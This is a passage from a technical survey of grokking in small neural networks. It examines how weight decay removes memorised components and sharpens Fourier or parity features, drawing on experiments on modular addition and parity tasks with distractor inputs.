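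To test this, they trained transformers of the same design with only one kind of circuit. For memorisation, they gave the training examples random labels, which leave nothing to generalise. For the Fourier circuit, they used large training sets and kept networks in which over 95% of the logits' norm came from waves of the right form. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits, whereas the Fourier networks needed the same norm at every size. The results varied a lot between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some Fourier ones.

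Varma and colleagues also ran the process in reverse. They trained a network on all 12,769 pairs until its accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, although the network still got every example in the subset right. They call this ungrokking. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They had predicted this because λ scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

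Ungrokking is difficult to explain if weight decay only removes noise. The Fourier circuit was clean and complete, but further training on a smaller dataset replaced it with memorised answers, because memorising that dataset required a smaller weight norm than the circuit did. Whether weight decay removes a feature therefore depends on the training set.

On Varma and colleagues' account, a stronger weight decay should change how soon a network generalises, but not which solution it ends up with. One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With p = 53, their networks never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. They suggest that memorising so few pairs takes little weight, so only a stronger decay makes the Fourier solution preferable. The runs at a weight decay of 1 may have been too short for the networks to generalise, and longer runs would be needed to check.

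The critical size is also less definite than the theory suggests. Networks that had already grokked kept a test accuracy of about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 training pairs. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same accuracy. A network's final weights therefore depend on its starting weights, which fits the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, under which the slow drift can end at a point that doesn't have the smallest norm overall.

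Close to the critical size, even the test loss can plateau for a long time and then change. In one run with 1,532 training pairs, test accuracy rose to about 0.55 and stayed there for ten million epochs. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 1. Varma and colleagues guess that the network had found a more efficient version of the Fourier circuit. They chose this run as a clear example, so it doesn't show how common such delays are.

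### Both circuits in a single run

Varma and colleagues also tracked the two circuits through an ordinary training run, in a transformer with the same hyperparameters as Nanda and colleagues used. They split the logits into two parts: waves in a + b − c, at any frequency, which they counted as the output of the Fourier circuit, and the rest, which they counted as memorisation. For each part, they recorded the logit of the correct answer.

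By epoch 200, training accuracy was perfect and the parameter norm had peaked. From then until epoch 1,500, the norm fell while both circuits' correct logits rose. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network may have been shedding irrelevant parameters. If so, some feature cleanup happened long before test loss began to fall at around epoch 3,500.

After epoch 4,000, the memorising circuit's correct logit was close to zero, but test loss kept falling. The Fourier circuit's correct logit was also falling by then, so a stronger Fourier signal can't explain the improvement. Varma and colleagues conclude that the memorising circuit's wrong answers to test questions were still disappearing. This supports the interpretation of excluded loss given above, that the cleanup phase mostly removes scores that no longer matter on the training set.

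The method separates the circuits imperfectly. On the training set both circuits favour the correct answer, so some memorised output looks like waves and is counted as part of the Fourier circuit. The method therefore tends to overestimate the Fourier circuit and underestimate memorisation. It also ignores the logits of wrong answers, which matter just as much for the loss.

### What was left at epoch 40,000

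The joint plateau is the period after epoch 14,000, which Nanda and colleagues call the stable phase. Their measures no longer change much, but the final network is still not entirely clean. One frequency explains over 85% of the variance in 433 neurons, while the other 79 fall short of this fairly generous threshold.

The outputs also contain leftover components. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every component of the logits outside the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The same deletion lowered the loss by 70% to 74% in the four networks with other seeds. The practical effect is tiny, as the typical probability of the correct answer rises from about 0.99999976 to 0.99999993. But the lower loss shows that, on balance, the other components made the network slightly worse.

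They are unlikely to be old weights that weight decay hadn't yet removed. Over the 26,000 epochs of the stable phase, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about 200 billion, so anything still visible at the end must have received some support from the loss gradient. A little memorisation might persist because it still lowers the training loss, as in the simulation with κ = 1.2. Another part may be a by-product of the Fourier circuit, because a ReLU applied to a pure wave also produces waves at multiples of its frequency. That part would not strictly be residue, and longer training would not remove it.

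A network can also answer well without a sparse spectrum. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Two of the resulting networks had test losses below 10⁻⁸, lower than the main network's. Their embeddings were less sparse, with Gini coefficients of 0.25 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks that generalised with weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training and that dropout requires redundancy.

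### Measures that require hindsight

Computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. The frequencies differ from seed to seed, and the four other networks used only three or four each, so nobody can compute these losses during a first run to decide when to stop it. A partial remedy for excluded loss is to delete each of the 56 frequencies in turn and take the highest loss. Nanda and colleagues report that this version gives broadly similar plots. It works without knowing which frequencies matter, but still requires knowing that the solution consists of frequencies.

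A measure that tracks grokking well on one task can work less well on a similar task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) measured how few frequencies dominate a layer and found this a good indicator of grokking for modular addition. For modular multiplication, a better indicator was how strongly each component was biased towards either a sine or a cosine.

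The phase boundaries are also approximate. Nanda et al. give no numerical rule for them and appear to have placed them by eye, at bends in the curves. Memorisation ended at around epoch 1,400 with all five seeds, but the timing of the later boundaries varied between runs. None of the measures predicts when the test loss will drop. He et al. also divide training into three phases but use the word "cleanup" differently. In their two-layer network, a rapid cleanup happens while the loss is still making the weights grow, and a second, very slow cleanup follows under weight decay alone.

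## Parity with distracting inputs in a small network

Nanda and colleagues had to work out how the finished network adds before they could tell which frequencies were residue. A parity task with distracting inputs avoids that step because the experimenter chooses which inputs matter, so any weight on the others can be identified as residue from the start. Pearce and colleagues used such a task to study why a network abandons a memorised solution, then applied what they found to their 24-neuron modular addition network.

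### Three relevant digits and 27 distractors

Each input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s, and the network must determine whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a single output, and it trains on a fixed set of 1,200 of the roughly one billion possible strings.

Parity makes the relevant digits hard to identify. Leon (2026) points out in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* that a relevant digit gives no information about the label on its own. Knowing two of the three relevant digits doesn't help either. In a sample of 1,200 strings, each digit agrees with the label about half the time, give or take 1.4 percentage points, and these chance deviations are as large for distractors as for relevant digits. A network can fit the training set by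 combining many of these deviations.

During the training plateau, Pearce and colleagues' network has large weights on all 30 digits, and its test accuracy is no better than chance. The weights on the distractors then shrink to very low values, and the network uses the first three digits to get every test string right. Most weights change smoothly, but test accuracy rises sharply when weight decay removes the last of the distractor weights.

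An invented example shows how accuracy can jump while the noise from distractors shrinks smoothly. Suppose the relevant digits contribute 1 to the score of the right answer, and the distractors add normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If s starts at 64 and halves every 1,000 steps, accuracy is only 60% at step 4,000, when s is 4, but 98% at step 7,000, when s is 0.5. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues make a similar argument about modular addition in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026). A network's answer becomes correct only when the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong score, so accuracy jumps if many test examples reach that point together.

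### Why the training loss rises

The training loss of the parity network rises slightly before the network generalises. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between slightly higher loss and smaller weights. Suppose the right answer scores 6 higher than the wrong one on every training string, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.0025. Reducing this margin to 5 raises the cross-entropy to 0.0067. If this allows the sum of the weights' absolute values to fall by 10, and λ is 0.001, the penalty falls by 0.01. The total therefore falls, even though the plotted loss more than doubles.

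The same reasoning applies to a single weight. Shrinking it by a small amount δ lowers the penalty by λδ and raises the cross-entropy by δ times the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that weight. Once the network has fitted its training set, these slopes are close to zero, so shrinking a weight lowers the sum of the two until the slope for that weight reaches λ.

This makes training loss a poor basis for early stopping, the common practice of ending a run once a monitored loss has stopped improving for a set number of steps. Unless that waiting period outlasted the rise, the run would end with a network that had memorised the training data but not generalised. Monitoring test accuracy wouldn't help, because it stays near chance until the jump.

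The extra training error may also help to build the clean solution. Pracher and colleagues prove that weight decay prevents certain networks trained with squared error from fitting their targets exactly. They treat the network's features as fixed for the moment and split the target into independent components. The fraction of each component that the network leaves unfitted is

Dλ / (Λ + Dλ)

Here D is 2 for a network with one hidden layer and no biases, and Λ measures how easily weight updates can change the output along that component. With λ = 0.001, the network fails to fit 0.2% of a component with Λ = 1, but 17% of one with Λ = 0.01. The largest relative errors are therefore in the components that the current features represent worst. These errors keep producing gradients that can strengthen the missing features.

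Pracher and colleagues assume without proof that correcting an error strengthens the matching feature. They tested their theory on modular addition, and it doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss and L1 penalty used in the parity experiment. But it gives a reason to expect features to grow while the weights shrink.

### L1 and L2 cleanup

Pearce and colleagues used an L1 penalty on this task, λ times the sum of the absolute weights. They report that the more usual L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, left the network with many small weights and redundant neurons.

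The two penalties shrink weights differently. Under gradient flow, a weight w that has no effect on the loss obeys

L1: w′ = −λ · sign(w), so |w| falls at a constant speed and reaches zero at time |w₀|/λ

L2: w′ = −λw, so w = w₀ · exp(−λt), which never reaches zero

For λ = 0.001, two such weights shrink as follows.

| Time | L1, starting at 1 | L2, starting at 1 | L1, starting at 0.1 | L2, starting at 0.1 |
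|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.005 |

The difference between L1 and L2 lasts longer for weights that have little effect on the loss. Suppose that, because of chance patterns in the training sample, the loss pushes a distractor weight upwards with a constant strength of 0.0002. Under L2, the penalty pulls the weight back with a strength of 0.001 times its size, so the weight settles at 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2. Under L1, the penalty pulls with the full strength of 0.001 however small the weight is, so it holds the weight at zero. In real training, steps are finite, so the weight hovers close to zero.

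Redundant neurons need a further explanation because they contribute to the network's output. The smallest L2 penalty for a feature is proportional to its strength c, the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Two copies of strength c/2 therefore have the same minimum penalty as one of strength c, so L2 does not push the network to merge them. Under L1, the minimum penalty in units of λ is 2√c for one copy and 2√(2c) for two, which is 41% more. L1 therefore favours merging duplicates if it is applied to both layers.

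L1 isn't always the better choice. In the three-weight model, (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same sum of absolute weights, so L1 would leave the network at the wrong solution, (3, 0, 0), while L2 moves it to the right one, (1, 1, 1). Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) found the opposite in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, where they trained a linear model to recover a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a limited set of measurements. The model recovered the list after a delay with L1, but could not with L2 alone at any initialisation scale. On addition modulo 97, networks grokked under either penalty.

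Transformers may be less suited to L1 regularization. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) note in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking when they trained transformers with L1. They add that L1's pull on a weight doesn't get stronger as the weight grows, so it may be too weak to restrain large weights.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

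In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) tracked whole neurons in networks learning parity. Each input had 40 digits, three of which determined the label, and each network had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons. They trained on 1,000 examples using SGD with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The experiment used the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for any example the network classifies correctly with a margin of at least 1. Once every training example has that margin, the loss has no gradient, and weight decay alone changes the weights until some example's margin falls below 1.

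To find the neurons that control the output, Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first. They looked for the smallest remaining group that gave the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. They call this group the active subnetwork and the number of neurons in it the effective sparsity, so a lower value means a sparser network. Measuring effective sparsity requires only the training inputs, whereas measuring restricted loss requires knowing the solution.

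The active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude just as the networks started to generalise. By the end of training, it had 6 neurons in three of the five networks and 8 in the other two. Those neurons alone could then reproduce the full network's predictions on the 100 test examples, while the predictions of the remaining neurons got worse.

Merrill and colleagues traced these final neurons back through training and compared them with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until slightly before the jump in test accuracy. The final neurons then grew rapidly, while the others slowly decayed. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew a little before the jump and then died out. The pattern was the same with a weight decay of 0.001 and with four relevant digits instead of three.

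Part of this result follows from the choice of groups, because the sparse group consists of the neurons with the largest incoming weights at the end of training and so must have outgrown the rest at some point. The timing is more informative, because growth begins just before the network generalises. It also suggests that the shrinking of distractor weights in the other experiment is only part of the process. Rapid growth in a few useful weights would make the jump steeper than shrinkage alone would, and it is compatible with the finding that most weights, though not necessarily all, change smoothly.

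Merrill and colleagues believe that the norm growth probably causes the sparse subnetwork to take over, but they infer this from the timing. Leon provides some evidence from an intervention on the same 40-digit task. He trained networks with a rule that periodically disconnected all but the largest weights. He tested seven mechanisms on parity and one other task, and this forced sparsity helped generalisation second most, after a rule that kept each neuron's activity near a target rate.

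The sizes 6 and 8 may indicate how the networks compute parity. Three digits have eight possible patterns, so eight neurons can each detect one pattern and push the output toward its label. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron version and speculate that their networks use one of these two designs. Four neurons are enough, but none of their networks learned that solution.

Pearce and colleagues call the four-neuron construction the solution in their experiment. This fits the calculation above, in which extra neurons increase the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty. But the two experiments also differ in loss function, size and training method, so the penalty may not be the reason. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that parity has many general solutions with different weight norms. If so, removing the distractors doesn't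 determine which of them remains.

The dense subnetwork may not be a pure lookup table. In a separate experiment on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that a transformer's test accuracy was above chance before it grokked. This accuracy matched the share of test questions that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the swapped pair in the training set. Some of what cleanup removes may therefore be a partial rule that the network no longer needs.

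In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), networks trained on simulated magnets also lost a substantial fraction of their active neurons while they grokked, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000. Their structure changed only slightly after that. As on parity, most of the visible cleanup was over by the time the joint plateau began.

### How much weight decay is enough

Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the 30-digit task, nine for each hyperparameter setting. With too little weight decay, the networks kept their memorised solutions. More decay made them generalise after a delay. With even more decay, the delay disappeared and training and test loss fell together. Too much decay prevented the networks from learning anything.

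The last two results make sense if the penalty has to be stronger than the pull of accidental patterns but weaker than the pull of the real rule. Within that range, it stops distractor weights from building up, while a stronger penalty removes the relevant weights too. L1 can also trap the weights at zero. If all weights have a small size ε, the part of the output that depends on the digits is of order ε², while the penalty is of order ε. Moving the weights slightly away from zero therefore adds more to the penalty than it takes off the cross-entropy, and the network stays stuck at a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as random guessing.

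The same ranges appear in modular addition. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs of addition modulo 97 at each of eight weight decay strengths.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | none | |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
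| 5.0 | none | |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, ten times as much decay made grokking about six times faster. At 2.0, it was slower and unreliable.

Runs with weak weight decay may fail only because they were too short. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 updates each, varying the learning rate and weight decay. At weak decay, the product of learning rate and weight decay was constant along the boundary between memorising and grokking. One would expect this if all these networks were moving towards generalisation at a speed set by that product, and training ended before some of them got there.

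An informal log, cybertronai's *Experiment WD_SWEEP* (2026), reports tests of seven weight decay values between 0.001 and 2 on a 20-digit parity task with three relevant digits. Every run stopped after 200 epochs, and only 0.01 and 0.05 worked. Merrill and colleagues, however, saw grokking at 0.001 on their 40-digit task, with the same loss function, learning rate and number of training examples. Their networks were five times as wide, so the 200-epoch limit may not be the only reason for the difference.

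Grokking can also occur without weight decay, so the range of weight decay values that produce it does not always have a lower limit. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which regularisation can change the length of the delay or keep the model from reaching a chosen test target.

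## Individual neurons in two-layer modular addition networks

Most neurons in the parity experiments either grew or died out. On modular addition, a neuron can also change what it responds to, starting with a mixture of frequencies and ending with a single one. This change is most directly visible in two-layer networks.

### A star in a 24-neuron network

Pearce and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 67. It has 24 neurons, each with 67 incoming and 67 outgoing weights, for a total of 3,216 weights. By the end of training, the neurons fall into four groups, with frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. To find out what such a group computes, Pearce and colleagues trained a smaller network in which they had already placed the numbers on a circle, so training only had to find the neurons' weights. This network reached perfect accuracy with five neurons.

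The five neurons ended up evenly spaced in phase, with input phases 72° apart and output phases twice as far apart, at 144°. Each neuron adds a correct signal to the scores, but also errors that depend on its phase. Over five evenly spaced phases, these errors cancel exactly if the neurons square their inputs and approximately if they use ReLU.

In the 24-neuron network, the frequency 7 group started to form such a star when the test loss improved after its short plateau near step 45,000. The group's combined output came closer to a pure wave. Pearce and colleagues show this in plots of one run but don't test whether the rearrangement caused the improvement. Measures of single neurons could miss this kind of cleanup, because a neuron can respond to exactly one frequency and still have a phase that leaves its group unbalanced.

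Weight decay produced these patterns only when at least one of the input and output matrices was a product of two trained matrices. When Pearce and colleagues trained both matrices directly, the network did not generalise, even with weight decay. The generalising solution has few frequencies, but its multiplied-out matrices have high norms, so applying decay directly to them discourages that solution. Applying decay to the factors favours a few strong components over many weak ones, as in the rank 3 matrix experiment of Boursier and colleagues.

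### Why the output phase doubles

He and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. Most of their runs trained on all 529 pairs, which leaves no test set and no grokking but makes it easier to see how features form. Each neuron ended with a single frequency. Together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies, with nearly equal strengths and phases spread evenly around the circle. In each neuron, the phase ψ of the output weights was twice the phase φ of the input weights, the same relation that produces the stars.

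A short calculation shows what the doubling does. Suppose the neurons square their inputs, which is easier to analyse than ReLU, and write ω for 2πk/p. For the question (a, b), a neuron with input weights cos(ωj + φ) and output weights cos(ωj + ψ) adds this amount to the score of answer c:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [ cos(ω(a + b − c) + 2φ − ψ) + 2 cos(ωc + ψ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ + ψ) ]

The first term in the brackets is the signal, and it peaks at the correct answer only if ψ = 2φ. The other two terms are errors that cancel over a group of neurons with balanced phases. He et al. prove that if such groups cover every frequency equally, the total score consists of a constant, a peak at the correct answer, and two peaks half as high at the answers 2a and 2b. These false peaks come from the factor in front of the brackets and are part of the clean solution, so a raised score on a wrong answer is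 not always a sign of residue.

The calculation seems to carry over to ReLU. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100%. With the cube or no activation function, it fell to about 4%, which is chance. ReLU equals ½(x + |x|), and the network apparently relies on the symmetric part, |x|.

Since this network uses every available frequency, its cleanup can't consist of dropping frequencies altogether. It has to happen inside each neuron.

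### How one frequency wins

A neuron starts with random amounts of all 11 frequencies. While the weights are still tiny, He and colleagues show, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the others. Let α and β be its magnitudes in the input and output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment of its phases. Then, approximately,

α′ = 2pαβ · cos D

β′ = pα² · cos D

D′ = −p(4β − α²/β) · sin D

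If D is less than a quarter turn, both magnitudes grow, and growth in one speeds up growth in the other. If D is larger, they shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D below a quarter turn. Under the starting conditions that He and colleagues assume, D always moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the magnitudes are larger. A frequency therefore grows fastest if it starts with large magnitudes and D close to zero. He and colleagues compare these starting values to lottery tickets.

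The feedback amplifies small initial differences in size between frequencies. Suppose that two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned, that α = √2·β for both, and that one starts 25% larger than the other. The equations then reduce to β′ = 2pβ² for each frequency. By the time the larger frequency has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown less than fivefold, so the larger is 26 times the size of the smaller.

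The competition between frequencies explains why one comes to dominate a neuron, but nothing in these equations removes the others. Once aligned, the losing frequencies also grow, but more slowly.

The proofs cover only this early competition. They assume squaring neurons, gradient flow on the full set of pairs, very small initial weights and no weight decay, and they apply only while the weights stay within a constant factor of their initial size. Under those conditions, a neuron that starts with one frequency keeps it, and its phases align. If a neuron starts with several frequencies of equal magnitude, the best-aligned one dominates with high probability. Outside these conditions, a neuron may not form a feature at all. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay may die or memorise one table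 entry. The claims He and colleagues make about pruning by weight decay are interpretations of experiments.

### Three stages of grokking

For those experiments, He and colleagues trained on a random 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2. The network grokked in three stages.

| | Memorisation (to about step 2,200) | Rapid cleanup (to about step 10,000) | Slow cleanup (after step 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
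| Training loss | falls quickly | low, still falling | near zero |
| Test loss | high | drops sharply | low |
| Test accuracy | falls to 0%, then rises to about 70% | approaches 100% | creeps up to 100% |
| Weight norm | rises fast | rises more slowly | falls |

The network's test accuracy of 70% comes from memorising swapped pairs, as in the transformer of Merrill and colleagues, rather than from partial generalisation. The network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so it gets a test pair (a, b) right once it has memorised (b, a). With 75% of the pairs in the training set, this alone should make about 72% of test answers correct. The network failed completely on test pairs whose swapped version was also missing from the training set.

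The mirror images also explain why test accuracy first fell from 5% to zero. By around step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirror images were also in the training set but got the other training pairs wrong. Those other pairs are the mirror images of test pairs, so test accuracy could rise only once the network had memorised them.

At step 2,200, most neurons already had a dominant frequency, along with weaker ones. During the next stage, the dominant frequency kept growing, the others faded, and the test loss dropped. The weight norm was still rising, whereas in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and cleanup. After step 10,000, the norm fell. Training loss was near zero by then and test accuracy was close to 100%, so this last stage is almost a joint plateau, though test accuracy was still improving very slowly.

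Weight decay alone can't clean up a neuron, because it would shrink all the neuron's frequencies by the same factor and leave the shape of its spectrum unchanged. The loss gradient must still be counteracting decay at the dominant frequency. He et al.'s description of the last stage as "driven solely by weight decay" therefore can't be literally true of cleanup. It may be more accurate to say that the loss gradient has become too weak to make the weights grow but still determines which of them decay.

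The terms "rapid" and "slow" may also exaggerate the difference between the two cleanups. If this run used the same learning rate as the others, weight decay removed 0.02% of each weight per step. Without a gradient from the loss to maintain it, a frequency would then shrink to 21% of its size between steps 2,200 and 10,000, leaving 4% of its squared weight. It would keep shrinking at the same rate, but so little would be left that the effect on the test loss would be small. Switching weight decay off at step 10,000 would test how much the last stage depends on it.

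### Weight decay as a survival threshold

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, add weight decay to the equations for the competition. In their network, each neuron has separate weights for the first number, the second number and the output. Consider one frequency in one neuron, and suppose that it has the same magnitude u in all three sets of weights and that its phases are aligned. Their equations then reduce to

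u′ = Cu² − λu

where C depends on the training data and the activation function. The loss makes u grow in proportion to its square, while decay shrinks it in proportion to u itself. A frequency that starts above λ/C therefore grows, and one that starts below it dies out. If λ/C is 0.1, a starting value of 0.11 leads to growth and one of 0.09 to extinction. The outcome is all or nothing.

The general condition allows for unequal magnitudes and misaligned phases. A frequency survives if, without weight decay, it would grow to infinity in less than time 1/λ. The frequency that would do so soonest comes to dominate the neuron. If no frequency meets the condition, all of the neuron's weights decay toward zero.

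Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, using 80% of the pairs and giving a tenth of the training examples random labels. The norms of most neurons shrank towards zero. A few neurons grew, each dominated by a single frequency. Their growth coincided with the rise in accuracy and was driven almost entirely by the correctly labelled examples.

Changing the strength of weight decay affected the result much as changing a threshold would. With λ = 0, the network memorised all the training examples and got no test answers right. With λ = 0.0001, it was almost perfect on the test set and on both kinds of training example. With λ = 0.0005, it still generalised but no longer fit the random labels. With λ = 0.001, training failed, as one would expect if no neuron started above the threshold. Wang and colleagues note that too much decay can push all the weights to zero.

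The equations are an approximation for small weights, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the approximation holds throughout training. To test it, they ran the simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, with 50 neurons and a modulus of 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those, the frequency was the same in both versions. With only three possible frequencies, random guesses would match about a third of the time.

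A high death rate among neurons may not be typical, since all neurons kept similar strengths in He and colleagues' runs on the full set of pairs. The optimiser may be one reason for the difference. Wang and colleagues add the penalty to the loss, while He and colleagues use AdamW, and Sager and colleagues found that many more neurons fall out of use when the penalty passes through Adam.

He and colleagues assume that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights, while Wang and colleagues derive this from how often each combination of inputs and answer occurs in the training data. The same method predicts a different set of patterns for XOR, a bit-by-bit operation on binary numbers, and the neurons of a network trained on XOR developed those patterns. For tasks simple enough for this method, researchers could therefore predict before training what a clean neuron should look like.

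### Two measures of purity

Let q_k be the share of a neuron's squared weight at frequency k, ignoring the constant part. The top share, which Wang and colleagues use, and the inverse participation ratio (IPR) are then

ρ = max_k q_k

IPR = Σ_k q_k²

The following invented neurons, each with 11 available frequencies, show where the two measures differ.

| Spectrum | Top share ρ | IPR |
|---|---|---|
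| 90% at one frequency, 1% at each of the others | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 50% at each of two frequencies | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% at one frequency, 5% at each of the others | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| equal at all 11 frequencies | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The top share ρ is easier to interpret, because 1 − ρ is the share of squared weight outside the main frequency. The IPR also depends on how the rest is distributed, so it can distinguish a neuron split between two frequencies from one with a single frequency and a lot of scattered noise.

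IPR values from different papers may not be comparable. He and colleagues' formula counts the sine and cosine parts of a frequency as separate components, so a pure wave scores from 0.5 to 1 depending on its phase, and a perfectly clean network with evenly spread phases averages 0.75. A Fourier transform that lists each frequency twice, as k and as p − k, gives every pure wave 0.5. An IPR curve that levels off below 1 therefore does not prove that residue remains.

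A neuron's input weights may not form a pure sine wave even when training is finished. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. In most neurons, the input weights formed a square wave, with nearly the same high value over half of each cycle and nearly the same low value over the other half. A perfect square wave has only about 81% of its squared weight at its main frequency and the rest at odd multiples of that frequency, which gives an IPR of about 0.67.

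These multiples seem useful. Swaroop also built networks by hand, and with 64 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 44% accuracy and cosines gave 37%. With 256 neurons the gap was small, at 98.5% against 97.9%. With squaring neurons, cosines did better than square waves. So a ReLU neuron whose weights became purer by either measure could end up slightly worse at its task.

He and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same thing. They started ReLU neurons with exactly one frequency, and small components at three and five times that frequency appeared in the input weights. According to their analysis, the loss pushes neurons towards the r-th multiple with a strength proportional to 1/r². Their proposition allows only odd multiples in the output weights, but even multiples also appeared there in their experiment. Since the loss produces these components, weight decay won't remove them completely.

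### Memorising neurons and wrong labels

Low purity alone doesn't show that a neuron memorises. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) tested the connection using random labels, which a network can only memorise. They trained 500 squaring neurons on half of all pairs modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels randomised. For each neuron, they averaged the IPR of its two sets of input weights and its output weights.

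Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the test set and the training set, including the training examples with wrong labels. Its neurons formed two clusters, one with high IPR and one with low. Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest IPR, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on the test set and the correct labels stayed high. When they started with the highest, test accuracy fell but the network still reproduced the wrong labels, so IPR did identify the memorising neurons in this network.

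Weight decay shifted the neurons towards high IPR.

| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | between 70% and 90% | near 100% |
| 15 | about 65% | near 100% |
| 20 | rises, then falls to chance | rises, then falls to chance |

At a weight decay of 15, almost no low-IPR neurons were left. The network's outputs followed the rule even for training examples with wrong labels, so its training accuracy was close to 65%, the share of labels that were correct. Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay converts memorising neurons into generalising ones. Their histograms compare separate networks after training, though, and don't track individual neurons during training.

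With regularisation, training and test accuracy both became high, and training accuracy later dropped suddenly to about 65%. This timing is the most relevant result for feature cleanup, because it shows that the network removed its memorised answers after it had already generalised. The removal lowered training accuracy only because some of the training labels were wrong. With correct labels, the rule gives the same answers as the memorised ones, so training accuracy would have stayed at 100%.

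At a weight decay of 20, the network generalised and then lost everything it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero. Doshi and colleagues saw this collapse only with adaptive optimisers and activation functions such as squaring, whose output near zero shrinks faster than the input. The collapse may happen because, according to the threshold equation, useful weights that fall below λ/C can't recover. These values of weight decay are extreme. With their learning rate of 0.01 and PyTorch's convention, a weight decay of 15 removes 15% of every weight at each step.

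Purity also doesn't measure how much influence a neuron has. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's output during training, also helped the networks ignore wrong labels. The low-IPR neurons remained but the layer gave them less weight, so a histogram of IPR values would show no cleanup.

The division into two kinds of neuron may not hold for ReLU networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained such networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% wrong labels. When they kept only each neuron's dominant frequency and deleted the rest of its weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even with 80% wrong labels. A network made of the deleted parts still reproduced many of the wrong labels but generalised poorly. Sorting whole neurons into two groups helped much less, so most neurons apparently contained both the rule and some memorised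 answers.

Swaroop found a similar hidden structure at 30% noise. The trained networks got 0.4% of the held-out answers right, but replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised this to 95.8%. Besides removing residue, this replacement corrects the shape of every wave and gives all neurons equal strength, so the result shows that the frequencies and phases were right, but not that removing residue alone would have been enough. When a network was trained on correct labels, the same replacement gave substantial accuracy as soon as the network had memorised its training set. Much of the later training therefore seems to sharpen features that are already there.

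Filtering also raised test accuracy in networks that Liu and Lu trained only on correct labels. Their standard runs lasted 200,000 epochs, so whatever the filter removed must have helped somewhat to lower the training loss, like the leftover components in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

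## Embedding rank after the test accuracy has risen

A network's embedding can still be far from its final form when its test accuracy is already high. Truong (2026) reports in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the embeddings of networks learning arithmetic modulo 59 kept concentrating into fewer directions for tens of thousands of steps after test accuracy passed 90%.

### Effective rank

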